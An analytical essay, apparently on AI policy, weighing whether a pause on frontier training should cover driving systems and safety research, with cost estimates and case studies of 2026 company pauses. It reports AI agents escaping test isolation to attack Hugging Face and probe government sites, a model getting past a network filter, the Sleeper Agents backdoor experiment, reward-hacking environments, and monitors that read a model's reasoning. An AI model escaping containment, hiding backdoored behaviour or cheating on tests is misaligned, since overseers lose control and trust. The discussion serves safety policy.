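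Observation is also less complete than the reply suggests, because a passer-by can see a crash but not whether software was steering. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) traced three more deaths to crashes in which, according to federal filings, Autopilot or FSD was engaged. They question how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted records. Teoh and colleagues write that their method of reading each report by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

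Driving software can be withdrawn only if someone uses the power to stop the cars. California suspended Cruise within weeks. The inquiry into Tesla's performance in poor visibility opened in October 2024 and was still running two years later, while the software stayed in use. NHTSA reports that Tesla's updated detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, so it probably wouldn't have affected the other six.

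With these corrections, the difference is one of degree, but it is still large. Nobody has described a plausible way for a lane-keeping fault to kill people on another continent who have never been near one of the cars, while the concern about a model that can break into networks or help design a weapon is that it could lead to deaths that far away.

The remedies also differ, as they did for facial recognition. Suspending Cruise's permits stopped taxis that a pause on training would have left running, and a ban on sales would not have protected Hugging Face. Equal concern for people's safety can therefore mean taking unsafe cars off the road and stopping unsafe training runs in the laboratory, rather than applying the same rule to both.

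### Objections from two directions

Critics of the reply can point out that the larger danger it cites is speculative. If a one-year pause reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by one in 10,000, it would save 1,000 lives on average. If the reduction were one in 10 million, it would save one. Nobody can currently measure which figure is closer to the truth, so the expected benefit of a pause varies by a factor of a thousand depending on which one is assumed. The crash comparisons also have wide margins of error, but they are much narrower than this.

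The computer scientist Andrew Ng opposed the 2023 letter partly for similar reasons. He wrote that only governments could stop every team from scaling up its language models, and that having them pause technologies they don't understand would be "awful innovation policy", according to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*. In 2024, while opposing a proposed California law on frontier models, he compared AI to an electric motor, which can go in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that governments should regulate applications of AI because safety depends on the application.

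Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took a similar position in an online conversation with Ng in April 2023. He accepted rules for products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research and development. Manheim lists him among the critics of a moratorium who agree that nobody should build dangerous systems.

Ng and LeCun's position treats cars and chatbots consistently. A government would test a driving system before it carried passengers and a medical chatbot before it advised patients, but it would not restrict the training of either. This works well if a system can do serious harm only after it becomes a product. In 2026, however, agents did harm during testing, and one got past a filter during training. Ng and LeCun could answer that a test with internet access already counts as use, and that a government should require better isolation and still leave training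 alone. That rule would be sensible and might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It would help less if a model could defeat the isolation, or if someone stole the model afterwards.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, examined the risks of large language models. In a joint statement, the four objected to the 2023 letter on different grounds. They argued that the harms of AI are already here and result from what people and companies do when they deploy automated systems. Their examples included the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the spread of synthetic media. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their systems produce. Axios reports that Bender had separately called the letter "dripping with #AIHype".

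Their complaint applies to driving more directly than Ng's does. If lawmakers spend a year negotiating limits on hypothetical models, they may have less time for the crash reports that companies redact and the mileage they keep secret. A person injured by a driver-assistance system could fairly ask why a possible disaster comes first. But the statement did not call for a pause on training driving models either. It called for disclosure and accountability, which are also what the driving evidence most obviously lacks.

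Advocates of a pause need not discount present harms. Manheim compares AI to a fire in the basement that has not yet reached the attic. He writes that the people in the basement deserve rescue for their own sake and that existing abuses need more drastic measures than current proposals offer. In practice, a frontier pause would probably take little directly from road safety, which has its own agencies and budgets, though it might still crowd road safety out of the news and the legislative calendar.

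### What a delay in driving would cost

The easiest way to make a pause consistent would be to include driving. That would have a cost in lives if driverless cars are safer than people, and a rough calculation gives its size. It depends on four assumptions:

- One per cent of US driving, about 33 billion miles a year, would otherwise move from people to a driverless system.
- Human drivers would have 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles on those journeys.
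- The driverless system would have 80% fewer.
- The pause delays the change by a full year.

Without the change, the expected number of deaths on those journeys is:

33 billion ÷ 100 million × 1.2 ≈ 400 a year

The driverless system would avoid 80% of them, or about 320. The assumption about safety matters most, as the table shows.

| Change in deaths with the driverless system | Effect of a one-year delay |
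|---|---|
| 80% fewer | About 320 more deaths |
| 50% fewer | About 200 more deaths |
| 20% fewer | About 80 more deaths |
| No change | No effect |
| 10% more | About 40 fewer deaths |

The 80% figure is close to Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, but nobody has demonstrated it for deaths. The death rate is national and includes rural highways, while Waymo's comparisons mostly cover city streets. If officials thought there was an even chance that the system was 80% safer or no safer, the expected number of deaths from the delay would be about 160. Officials couldn't responsibly choose any row of the table for a system with no reliable crash rate, such as Tesla's.

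The first assumption is also generous. Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week in March, or roughly 210 million a year. One per cent of US driving is nearly 160 times as much. At Waymo's actual scale, the same calculation gives about two deaths avoided a year. There would also be fewer serious injuries. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers, which would mean about 40 fewer such crashes a year over 210 million miles.

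A pause on training would usually lead to fewer deaths than taking self-driving cars off the road, because existing cars could keep driving. Suppose the current software avoids 80% of deaths and can expand to new cities without further training. If a year of training would have raised that to 85%, the pause would lead to about 20 additional deaths over 33 billion miles, compared with 320 if the cars were taken off the road. If the company cannot expand at all without retraining, for example because its cars have never driven in snow, the pause could lead to nearly 320.

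Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, to support early expansion. In RAND's model, putting driverless cars on the road when they were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This result depends on the cars being at least slightly safer from the start, so it does not support releasing a system whose safety is unknown.

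Pausing language models would also delay their benefits. A more capable general-purpose model might speed up medical research or help people who cannot afford a lawyer. Advocates who exempt driving because a delay would lead to more deaths have to consider these benefits as well. They are harder to estimate than the benefits of driving systems, but that does not show that they are small.

### The version that survives

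Consistency does not require treating language models and cars identically. Pausing the training of a well-tested driving system would do little about the crashes its existing software causes, and it could delay fixes and lead to more deaths. The harm from a new frontier model is less certain, but it could spread much further and would be harder to undo.

A narrower version of the argument is sound. If the reason for a pause is unbounded, hidden or irreversible harm, drafters should apply that criterion to every system, whatever its developer calls it. The pause would then cover a specialised drug-design model that can invent poisons, but not a small language model that can only suggest recipes, or an ordinary driving model. A company that can update millions of cars remotely should still have to show that it can stop them safely if an update goes wrong.

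The same version supports letting car companies train only if someone else can see when their products are dangerous and take them off the road. That requires published mileage, crash reports that outsiders can read and a regulator willing to suspend a service. California had enough of this in October 2023 to stop Cruise's taxis. If the state had let them keep running while the federal government, citing public safety, stopped laboratories from training chatbots, the charge of inconsistency would have been fair.

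## Whether safety research would be paused too

Advocates who would pause the training of frontier models but not of driving systems still have to decide whether to pause safety research on frontier models. The 2023 letter's signatories wanted more of that research during a pause. Many safety researchers never train a large model, so a pause on training wouldn't stop their work, but others need to train one to do their research.

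### What safety researchers need

Interpretability researchers look inside existing models for patterns of activity that correspond to ideas such as "Paris" or "this is a lie". They need the model's parameters and enough chips to run it, which is inference, but they often train small helper models too. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) contains more than 400 of these helpers, called sparse autoencoders, which separate the internal activity of Google's small Gemma 2 models into parts that people can try to interpret. DeepMind said the project used about 15% as much computation as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, or roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. Under the MIRI draft, the project would need approval if officials added all the runs together. The average helper took less than 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so it would not need approval if officials counted each run separately.

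Evaluators give a model tasks and record what it does. To test an agent, they supply tools such as a web browser or a command line, and sometimes a copy of a company's network to attack. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so a training pause wouldn't stop it either. Some evaluators also fine-tune the model, for example so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests and they can test whether it is able to carry them out. A pause that covered post-training would stop this fine-tuning.

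Developers also use post-training to teach a model to be honest or to refuse to help with a weapon. Some safety researchers use it to make a model worse on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, which failed to remove the hidden behaviour, especially in the largest models. A rule that allowed post-training only if it made a model safer would forbid this experiment, even though it exposed an important limit of developers' safety methods. The MIRI draft would allow such work without permission below 10²² FLOP and with approval up to 10²³.

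Researchers can answer a few questions only by training a new model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model would stay ignorant of biological weapons if its developers removed the relevant material from the training text. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion word pieces, then tried to teach them the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 300 million word pieces of this further training, far more than models with safeguards added afterwards. Each full pretraining run took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, so it would need approval under both the MIRI draft and PauseAI's proposal, but a pause on frontier models alone would not affect it.

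Every version of a pause would stop safety research that needs a new frontier model, unless officials made an exception. Researchers might want such a model to learn whether a control method still works on a system more capable than any built so far. OpenAI's researchers, for example, monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works on a problem. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said this may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without showing it. A monitoring method that works on this year's models could therefore fail on next year's, and researchers might not find out until someone had trained one.

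### The case for an exemption

If a six-month pause also stopped safety research, developers would end it with the same methods for controlling AI as before and probably with more chips. A pause that lasts until developers can guarantee safety, as PauseAI proposes, would be harder to end, because the research needed to meet that condition would have stopped.

The statement that Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published on 30 November has a similar structure. In OpenAI's text, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they propose a series of capability thresholds, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first threshold would mainly test whether people can still monitor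 the models, so a developer waiting there would need its monitoring researchers even more.

Security engineers also have a case for an exemption. Brockman said that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" and moved the engineers to securing its systems with the help of AI models. Anthropic delayed its next model, which helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. If a pause kept security engineers from using the newest models, a company's model parameters might be easier to steal.

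Much of this argument, however, is for letting people keep running models. It is a good reason not to pause inference, but a weaker reason to allow new training for safety purposes.

### How safety research makes models more capable

The best-known safety technique also best illustrates the danger of exempting safety research from a pause. Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Dario Amodei, described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to give an AI system a goal that is hard to write as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and chose the better one. A separate model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the system to behave in ways that this model scored highly. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

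OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Long Ouyang and colleagues (2022), describes the result, InstructGPT. On tasks where the answer had to come from a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also so much more useful that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By the end of 2022, OpenAI had used a similar method to build ChatGPT, whose success drew a lot of money into the field.

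None of the proposed compute thresholds would have stopped this work. Ouyang and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3 and about half of what the MIRI draft would allow without permission. Officials could have exempted the work because its purpose was safety research, even though its main effect was not on safety.

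Research that only studies existing models can also help improve capabilities, though more slowly. In 2022, interpretability researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues built a small test around this ability and used it to design H3, a network meant to process long texts with less computation than a transformer. The interpretability work contributed to capabilities without anyone breaking a rule or misdescribing a project.

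Defenders of an exemption can argue that InstructGPT mostly made existing abilities easier to use, and that OpenAI would have found another way to make GPT-3 follow instructions. There is some evidence for the second point. Ouyang and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3 only on good answers written by people, which took less than a tenth as much computation as InstructGPT, and people preferred that version to plain GPT-3 too. Defenders can add that a world with powerful models and no way to train them to behave well would hardly be safer.

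These are fair replies, but the label is still a poor basis for an exemption. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning teaches current models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. A developer can teach all of these in a single run, so an official who exempted reinforcement learning because it makes models honest would also exempt the training that makes them better programmers.

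An exemption based on what the work requires would be safer than one based on its stated purpose. Researchers could run and study any existing model. They could also post-train one using up to a fixed amount of computation, with tests of its general abilities before and after, as suggested above for driving companies and hospitals. An improvement in programming or biology would count against the project even if the researchers had been trying to make the model honest. InstructGPT shows why these tests matter more than the limit on computation. Training new large models would not be automatically exempt.

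### Approving selected runs

Under PauseAI's proposal, an international agency could approve individual training runs. For new models, this could replace a general exemption for safety research. PauseAI worries that developers would stretch the definition of "narrow AI", and that worry applies at least as well to "safety". Nearly every frontier laboratory can describe its work as an attempt to build AI safely, and Anthropic's founders said they started the company to do that. An agency reviewing one run at a time can ask what the researchers want to learn, whether a smaller model would be enough, and who will have access to the parameters afterwards.

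The *Deep Ignorance* models would probably pass. They are far less capable than GPT-4, their purpose requires pretraining, and a smaller experiment might not have shown whether the method works on models that people use. A laboratory that wanted to train the world's most capable model to test whether it deceives people would have much more trouble, because PauseAI's proposal would require it to guarantee the model's safety before running the experiment meant to assess it. In practice, researchers could train modest new models but would have to study existing ones for everything else.

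This exclusion would delay some knowledge. The delay seems acceptable because the excluded experiment would create the kind of dangerous model that the pause is meant to prevent, and training the model for research would not make it less dangerous. Researchers also have many unanswered questions about existing models.

OpenAI now writes something that resembles an application to such an agency. Altman said in September that the company prepares a "safety case" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run that it expects to raise a model's capabilities meaningfully, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Altman said that earlier company frameworks had focused on releasing finished models and that developers now needed tools for the development stage. Unlike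 in PauseAI's scheme, OpenAI both writes the case and decides whether to accept it.

### Pausing after a dangerous finding

*Coordinated Pausing*, the 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, gives safety research a larger role, because under its scheme a failed safety test starts the pause and further safety work ends it. During the pause, researchers need access to the failed model so they can analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place. A developer that switched the model off and locked away its parameters would comply with the pause but make this analysis impossible. The scheme therefore has to stop some work on the model, such as further training and release, while allowing safety research on it.

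Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions of a pause. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily and public pressure is the only penalty for carrying on. Developers could instead sign an agreement, or all hire the same auditor and promise to pause when any participant's model fails. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause. They thought the idea promising but warned that an agreement among competitors to pause might break antitrust law, which forbids rivals to coordinate in ways that reduce competition. In September, Altman took the view that laboratories needn't wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin giving the public confidence in their safety. But he was talking about measures that each company can take by itself, and the legal risk is greatest for a joint pause.

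A scheme of this kind has an advantage over the fixed six-month pause in the 2023 letter because it gives a reason for stopping and a condition for restarting. But it works only if evaluators can test dangerous models safely, which they could not always do in 2026.

### What companies stopped in 2026

Recent pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show how developers treat safety research when they write the rules themselves. When OpenAI halted frontier training in August, it moved resources to safety, Heath reports. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) attributes the slowdown to concerns about security and alignment. According to Axios, the halt covered two weeks of "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning, presumably the training that prepares a model for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run stayed on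 hold until 28 August.

The September halt was broader. After the network-filter incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Anthropic's measures came between the two. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a halt to external cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments, where a model practises tasks and earns rewards.

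| Date | Work stopped | Work continued | Treatment of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks; largest planned frontier run until 28 August | Existing products | More resources, though some safety training may have stopped with the rest |
| Anthropic, described 31 August | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Apparently, lower-risk training | No general exemption: some evaluations stopped |
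| OpenAI, announced by 25 September | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models, and probably use of the best ones without tools | Evaluations stopped; safety and security work was the purpose of the pause |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and existing products | More staff; safety and security research exempt from a 14-day wait on new models |

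It is unclear whether OpenAI's September pause has ended. The company said at the time that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Altman and Brockman's statement of 30 November refers to the pause in the past tense, as something the company did to carry out safety and security work "at a real competitive cost", in Free Press Journal's paraphrase. That wording could describe a pause that is over or one that continues in some form.

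No company in these cases stopped capability work while continuing everything it called safety. The August halt probably affected safety training, because preparing a model for release normally includes teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. In September, OpenAI's security engineers were busy while its evaluators, who also do safety research, had to wait.

### When the evaluation is the hazard

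The companies stopped evaluations because some had become dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face and the breaches by Anthropic's models both happened during tests. Testing whether a model can break into a network means letting it try, with real tools and often with its usual restrictions relaxed. If the test environment isn't fully isolated, a capable model that has been told to attack could reach systems outside it.

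A pause limited to training would not have stopped those tests, because they needed only inference. MIRI's draft lists safety evaluations among its possible exemptions, which makes sense for a limit on training but would give no protection against a break-out. How much containment an evaluation needs depends on what the model can reach during it. A written virology quiz needs little, while a test of an autonomous agent with a command line needs a great deal, even if the people running it are very safety-minded.

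When developers stop evaluations, they know less about their models. This matters little if training stops as well, as it did at OpenAI in September, because no more capable model will arrive in the meantime. It matters more if other training continues, as seems to have happened at Anthropic in August, because a model could gain a dangerous ability while the tests that would reveal it are suspended. A company that suspends an evaluation for safety reasons should therefore also suspend the training it was meant to check, unless the company has another test that would do the same job.

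In the scheme that *Coordinated Pausing* proposes, developers need evaluations both to discover that they should pause and to show that they can resume. If the evaluations have to stop too, nobody can show that it is safe to resume. In that case, work on secure test environments would have to come first, and no pause should forbid it.

### Amodei's waiting period

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei tries more deliberately to separate safety research from capability work. He gives three reasons against stopping AI development altogether: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he wants to slow development down, and one of his five principles for legislation is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their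 own successors without human involvement.

Under the limit described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a frontier developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, but safety work would be exempt throughout. The wait would apply to any work that advances the next models, including human developers' ordinary use of AI as an aid, which Amodei doesn't count as full self-improvement.

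Anthropic is trying a shorter wait on itself. If it finished training a model on 1 March, its researchers could use the model for capability work from 15 March. Under the proposed law, they would have to wait until at least 30 April, and possibly until 30 May. Mynavi News explains that human researchers would have that time to examine the new model. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait, and he presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

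Unlike every compute limit in the earlier proposals, the rule restricts one use of a finished model and stops no training run. Staff can keep using the old model during the wait, so the slowdown depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model would make research 10% faster, a developer loses about a day and a half of progress at the old speed during a 14-day wait, and about nine days during a 90-day wait. If it would double the speed, the losses are 14 and 90 days. The rule slows developers little when models improve gradually and a lot when one makes a large jump, which is roughly what its purpose requires.

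According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI. The pause would slow capability research that relies so heavily on AI. Safety researchers use the same models, but an exemption would let them produce results at full speed from the first day.

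Suppose a new model doing safety work finds that a training environment rewards programs that cheat on their tests. It rewrites the environment so that only correct programs earn a reward. The next model trained there will be more honest and also a better programmer. Anthropic could reasonably call the work safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the 14-day rule lets Anthropic itself decide where "capabilities work" ends and "safety-targeted work" begins.

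Outside evaluators working inside the company could review such decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give them access like an employee's, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators are not getting all of it, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A simpler safeguard would be to let safety researchers use the new model at once, but keep the code and training environments it produces out of frontier training runs until the wait is over. Security fixes would be an obvious exception.

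Anthropic postponed pretraining to gain time to strengthen protection of its parameters and improve alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company is also reviewing its pretraining data and training environments. Global News reports that Anthropic also limited use in the same announcement, pushing back the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up.

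Tech Trenches doubts that the postponement was much of a sacrifice. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it was delaying a new base model for more than a month, and nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. It also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length may matter in a close race and still be too short for much alignment research.

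Lifland thinks it is far too short. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems speeding up their work, and he calls the companies' plans for such help "nebulous". He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, the terms of a safety exemption matter more, because small gains in capability that hardly count over six weeks could add up over ten years. The research would also be needed more, so a long pause would call for a narrow exemption rather than none.

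### A limit that ignores post-training

OpenAI's proposed thresholds would treat safety research differently again, because of what they measure. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, together with other evaluations, as the basis for the thresholds. Perplexity comes from a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. For each word piece in a test text, the model gives a probability p to the piece that actually comes next. The two quantities are:

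loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely pieces of text. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI's leaders regard it as their closest approximation to a model's IQ. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. The laboratories would promise not to pass each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and saying he was eager to work on shared measures.

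Developers measure this loss after pretraining, and, as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A limit on loss alone would therefore exempt all post-training. Hubinger's experiment could go ahead without an application, and so could a long run of reinforcement learning that made a model much better at breaking into networks. The limit would also have allowed the training that OpenAI halted in August. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. OpenAI's "other evaluations" would have to detect any capabilities that post-training adds, and developers would still have to run those evaluations in an environment the model could not escape.

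## How firms with both products and frontier research would respond

A pause with exemptions for driving, vision and some safety research would affect companies very unevenly. Alphabet could stop training new versions of Gemini and still develop driving software at Waymo, whereas Anthropic sells little besides Claude. No government has imposed such a pause, so any account of how companies would respond is a prediction, based on industries where officials set similar cut-offs and on what AI companies did when people called for slowdowns in 2023 and 2026.

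### What a pause would leave each company

Suppose a government stops the training of new general-purpose models above some size, but lets companies keep selling existing models and keep training specialised systems. The table shows what each company would have left.

| Company | General-purpose models | Specialised AI | Other business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Gemini | Waymo's driving system; AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Advertising, cloud computing |
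| Tesla, with SpaceX and its AI arm xAI | Grok | Tesla's driving software and humanoid robots | Cars, rocket launches, satellite internet |
| Meta | Models behind the Meta AI assistant | Vision models such as SAM 3; systems that choose advertisements | Advertising |
| Nvidia | Nemotron | Alpamayo driving models | Chips |
| Amazon | Nova | Zoox driverless taxis, Rekognition, warehouse robots | Retail, cloud computing |
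| Baidu | Ernie | Apollo Go driverless taxis | Search advertising, cloud computing |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | Driver assistance in its electric cars | Phones, appliances, cars |
| OpenAI | GPT | A few models, such as Whisper for transcribing speech | Little beyond access to its models |
| Anthropic | Claude | Nothing comparable | Little beyond access to its models |

The first seven are mixed-portfolio firms, which develop both frontier models and specialised products. Such a firm can keep using its chips during a pause, because an H100 works as well on road video as on text. Suppose a company uses 40,000 H100s for frontier training. At about $31,000 each, the price implied by the MIRI paper's figures, they cost $1.25 billion. If they last five years, leaving them idle for six months wastes about $125 million. A company with a driving unit can avoid much of that loss by lending the chips to that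 unit.

Researchers can move too, though less easily. Waymo's planner works much like a language model, so someone who trains chatbots would recognise most of the methods but would have to learn about sensors, traffic and vehicle safety. Revenue from advertising or car sales would still fund their salaries.

OpenAI and Anthropic would have fewer other uses for their staff and chips, but they could still run existing models for more customers, improve the software around those models, and do whatever safety research and post-training the rule allowed. A short pause might therefore cost them little revenue, but a long one would be harder on them because their models would age and customers could leave for a developer in a country outside the pause.

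However, a driving unit can use only so much computation. Larger planners also need more driving data, and a company needs cars on the road to collect it. If Alphabet gave Waymo all of Gemini's training chips, many would probably sit idle or run experiments of little value.

Ownership also limits transfers. Elon Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, but they have different shareholders, who could object if one company gave chips or staff to the other. Still, CNBC reported in June 2024 that Musk had told Nvidia to send thousands of processors reserved for Tesla to his companies X and xAI instead. He replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn them on.

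Nvidia could keep training driving models during a pause, but its main business is selling chips, and sales could fall because many of its customers buy them for frontier training. Amazon and Google would be exposed in a similar way, though less so, since both have invested in Anthropic and rent it computing capacity.

### Moving staff and chips to exempt work

The simplest prediction is that firms with both products and frontier research would put more people and chips into the work they could still do. Many advocates of regulation would consider this a success. Yoshua Bengio, who advised on the 2023 letter, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that a law requiring more oversight of general-purpose systems would encourage developers to create specialised ones. In the testimony, available on openparliament.ca, he said that most applications in business, science and medicine need a system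 specialised in one kind of question.

Bengio was talking about oversight, but a pause would push companies harder in the same direction because it would stop new general-purpose models altogether. If Google's researchers spent six months on tumour detection instead of the next Gemini, their work would serve the exemption's purpose.

He also said that developers can make a general-purpose model much more innocuous by turning it into one that knows only about specific questions. Whether this works depends on the method, since fine-tuning alone may leave the model's other abilities in place.

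Moving chips to other projects could also speed up dangerous specialised work. A company with chips left idle by a pause on chatbots might train larger models for designing proteins or drugs, and some of those models could help someone make a poison or a pathogen. The pause would then increase that risk while reducing the risk from chatbots. Drafters who expect companies to move into biology would also need to require tests for dangerous abilities in biological models of any size.

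Most of the staff transfers reported at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were to safety and security. That fits the prediction for companies with few specialised products, but it is little evidence of what Alphabet or Meta would do. No rule has yet forced either company to stop frontier training, so nobody has seen where they would move the staff who work on it.

### Calling general research product work

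A company could also continue banned training under another name. PauseAI feared that a company might describe a general-purpose model as driving software, then use it as a chatbot once the pause ended.

A simple calculation shows when such relabelling pays. Suppose it is worth 10 to the company if nobody notices, and costs the company 40 if officials catch it. The units could be millions of dollars or anything else. If p is the chance of detection, the expected gain is:

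(1 − p) × 10 − p × 40 = 10 − 50p

This is positive only when p is below 0.2, so relabelling pays only if the chance of detection is less than 20%. For a gain G and a penalty L, the break-even chance is:

G ÷ (G + L)

The result depends heavily on what a lead in frontier AI is worth. If the gain were 160 and the penalty stayed at 40, relabelling would be profitable at any chance of detection below 80%. Officials would have to raise the penalty to 640 to bring the break-even chance back to 20%. Fines that would ruin a hospital supplier might therefore do little to deter a frontier laboratory.

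Repeated inspections make relabelling easier to deter. If an inspector has a 10% chance of noticing it on each visit, three independent visits give a 27% chance, which is enough to deter the company in the original example. False accusations weaken deterrence by making honest work less profitable. If officials wrongly penalised 5% of honest projects, honest work would carry an expected cost of 2, and relabelling would be profitable up to a 24% chance of detection.

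Firms with both products and frontier research have more opportunities to relabel training, but they may also have more to lose. Alphabet could hide a general model in its existing driving unit, Waymo, whereas Anthropic would struggle to explain why it needed a driving unit. If officials could withdraw Waymo's exemption in response, the penalty would include the delay to Waymo. Raising the penalty from 40 to 90 in the original example would lower the break-even chance to 10%.

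The calculation assumes that a company acts like a single calculating person, which is not true. Engineers may refuse to take part, executives may persuade themselves that a broad model is the best way to drive a car, and some companies will obey the law even when cheating would be profitable. The numbers are also invented, so they illustrate the incentive but don't predict how many companies would cheat.

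### Heavier cars in Japan

Carmakers have faced rules with cut-offs for decades. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) measures how they responded to Japanese fuel-economy rules, which set lower targets for heavier vehicles. The targets fell in steps, so a carmaker whose vehicle was slightly below a weight cut-off could get an easier target by adding weight, without improving the engine.

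Ito and Sallee found far more vehicles at the weights where the target dropped than they would have expected if carmakers had ignored the steps, a pattern economists call bunching. They estimated that carmakers had made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier in response to the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to the people they hit, and they put the resulting loss at roughly $1 billion a year. The published version, Ito and Sallee (2018), also finds that weight rose in response to the rule.

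In a simulation, however, the weight-based rule worked better than a single target for all cars when companies could not trade compliance with one another, because it set looser targets for vehicles that would have been expensive to improve. An exemption for driving models has a similar justification, since stopping them would cost a lot and do little about the danger from general-purpose models.

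The Japanese evidence supports the prediction that companies will change a product to get an easier rule, even when the change makes the product worse. Adding road video to a chatbot's training data would be the AI equivalent of adding 110 kilograms to a car. An exemption based on purpose could be easier to game than the Japanese rule, because officials can't measure a company's reasons for training a model as they can measure a car's weight.

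The comparison is weaker for a compute threshold. A developer that stops just below 10²⁴ FLOP has done what the drafters asked, and being close to the limit doesn't make the run more dangerous. Many runs just below the threshold would matter mainly if better algorithms were making those models as capable as the ones the rule prohibits.

### Cars that became trucks

American fuel-economy rules have set an easier standard for light trucks than for passenger cars. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025) attributes the near end of station wagon production to this difference. Manufacturers replaced station wagons with minivans and crossovers, which carry families in much the same way but count as light trucks.

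Subaru's Outback shows how small the necessary changes could be. According to Grist's *Subaru Outback to Become “Light Truck” to Avoid Fuel Economy Rules*, Subaru altered the ground clearance and the position of the rear bumper, which moved even the sedan into the truck category. The 2005 fuel economy standard was 21.2 miles per gallon for light trucks and 27.5 for cars. In a statement printed in The Auto Channel's *Subaru 2005 Outback Classified as Light Truck* (2004), however, Subaru said it had redesigned the car mainly because customers wanted more features found in sport utility vehicles.

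Both explanations may be true, which makes such cases hard to judge. An AI company that adds general abilities to a driving model could likewise say that a car needs common sense to cope with a burning vehicle or a police officer's gestures. The company might well be right, but it would also end up with a general-purpose model.

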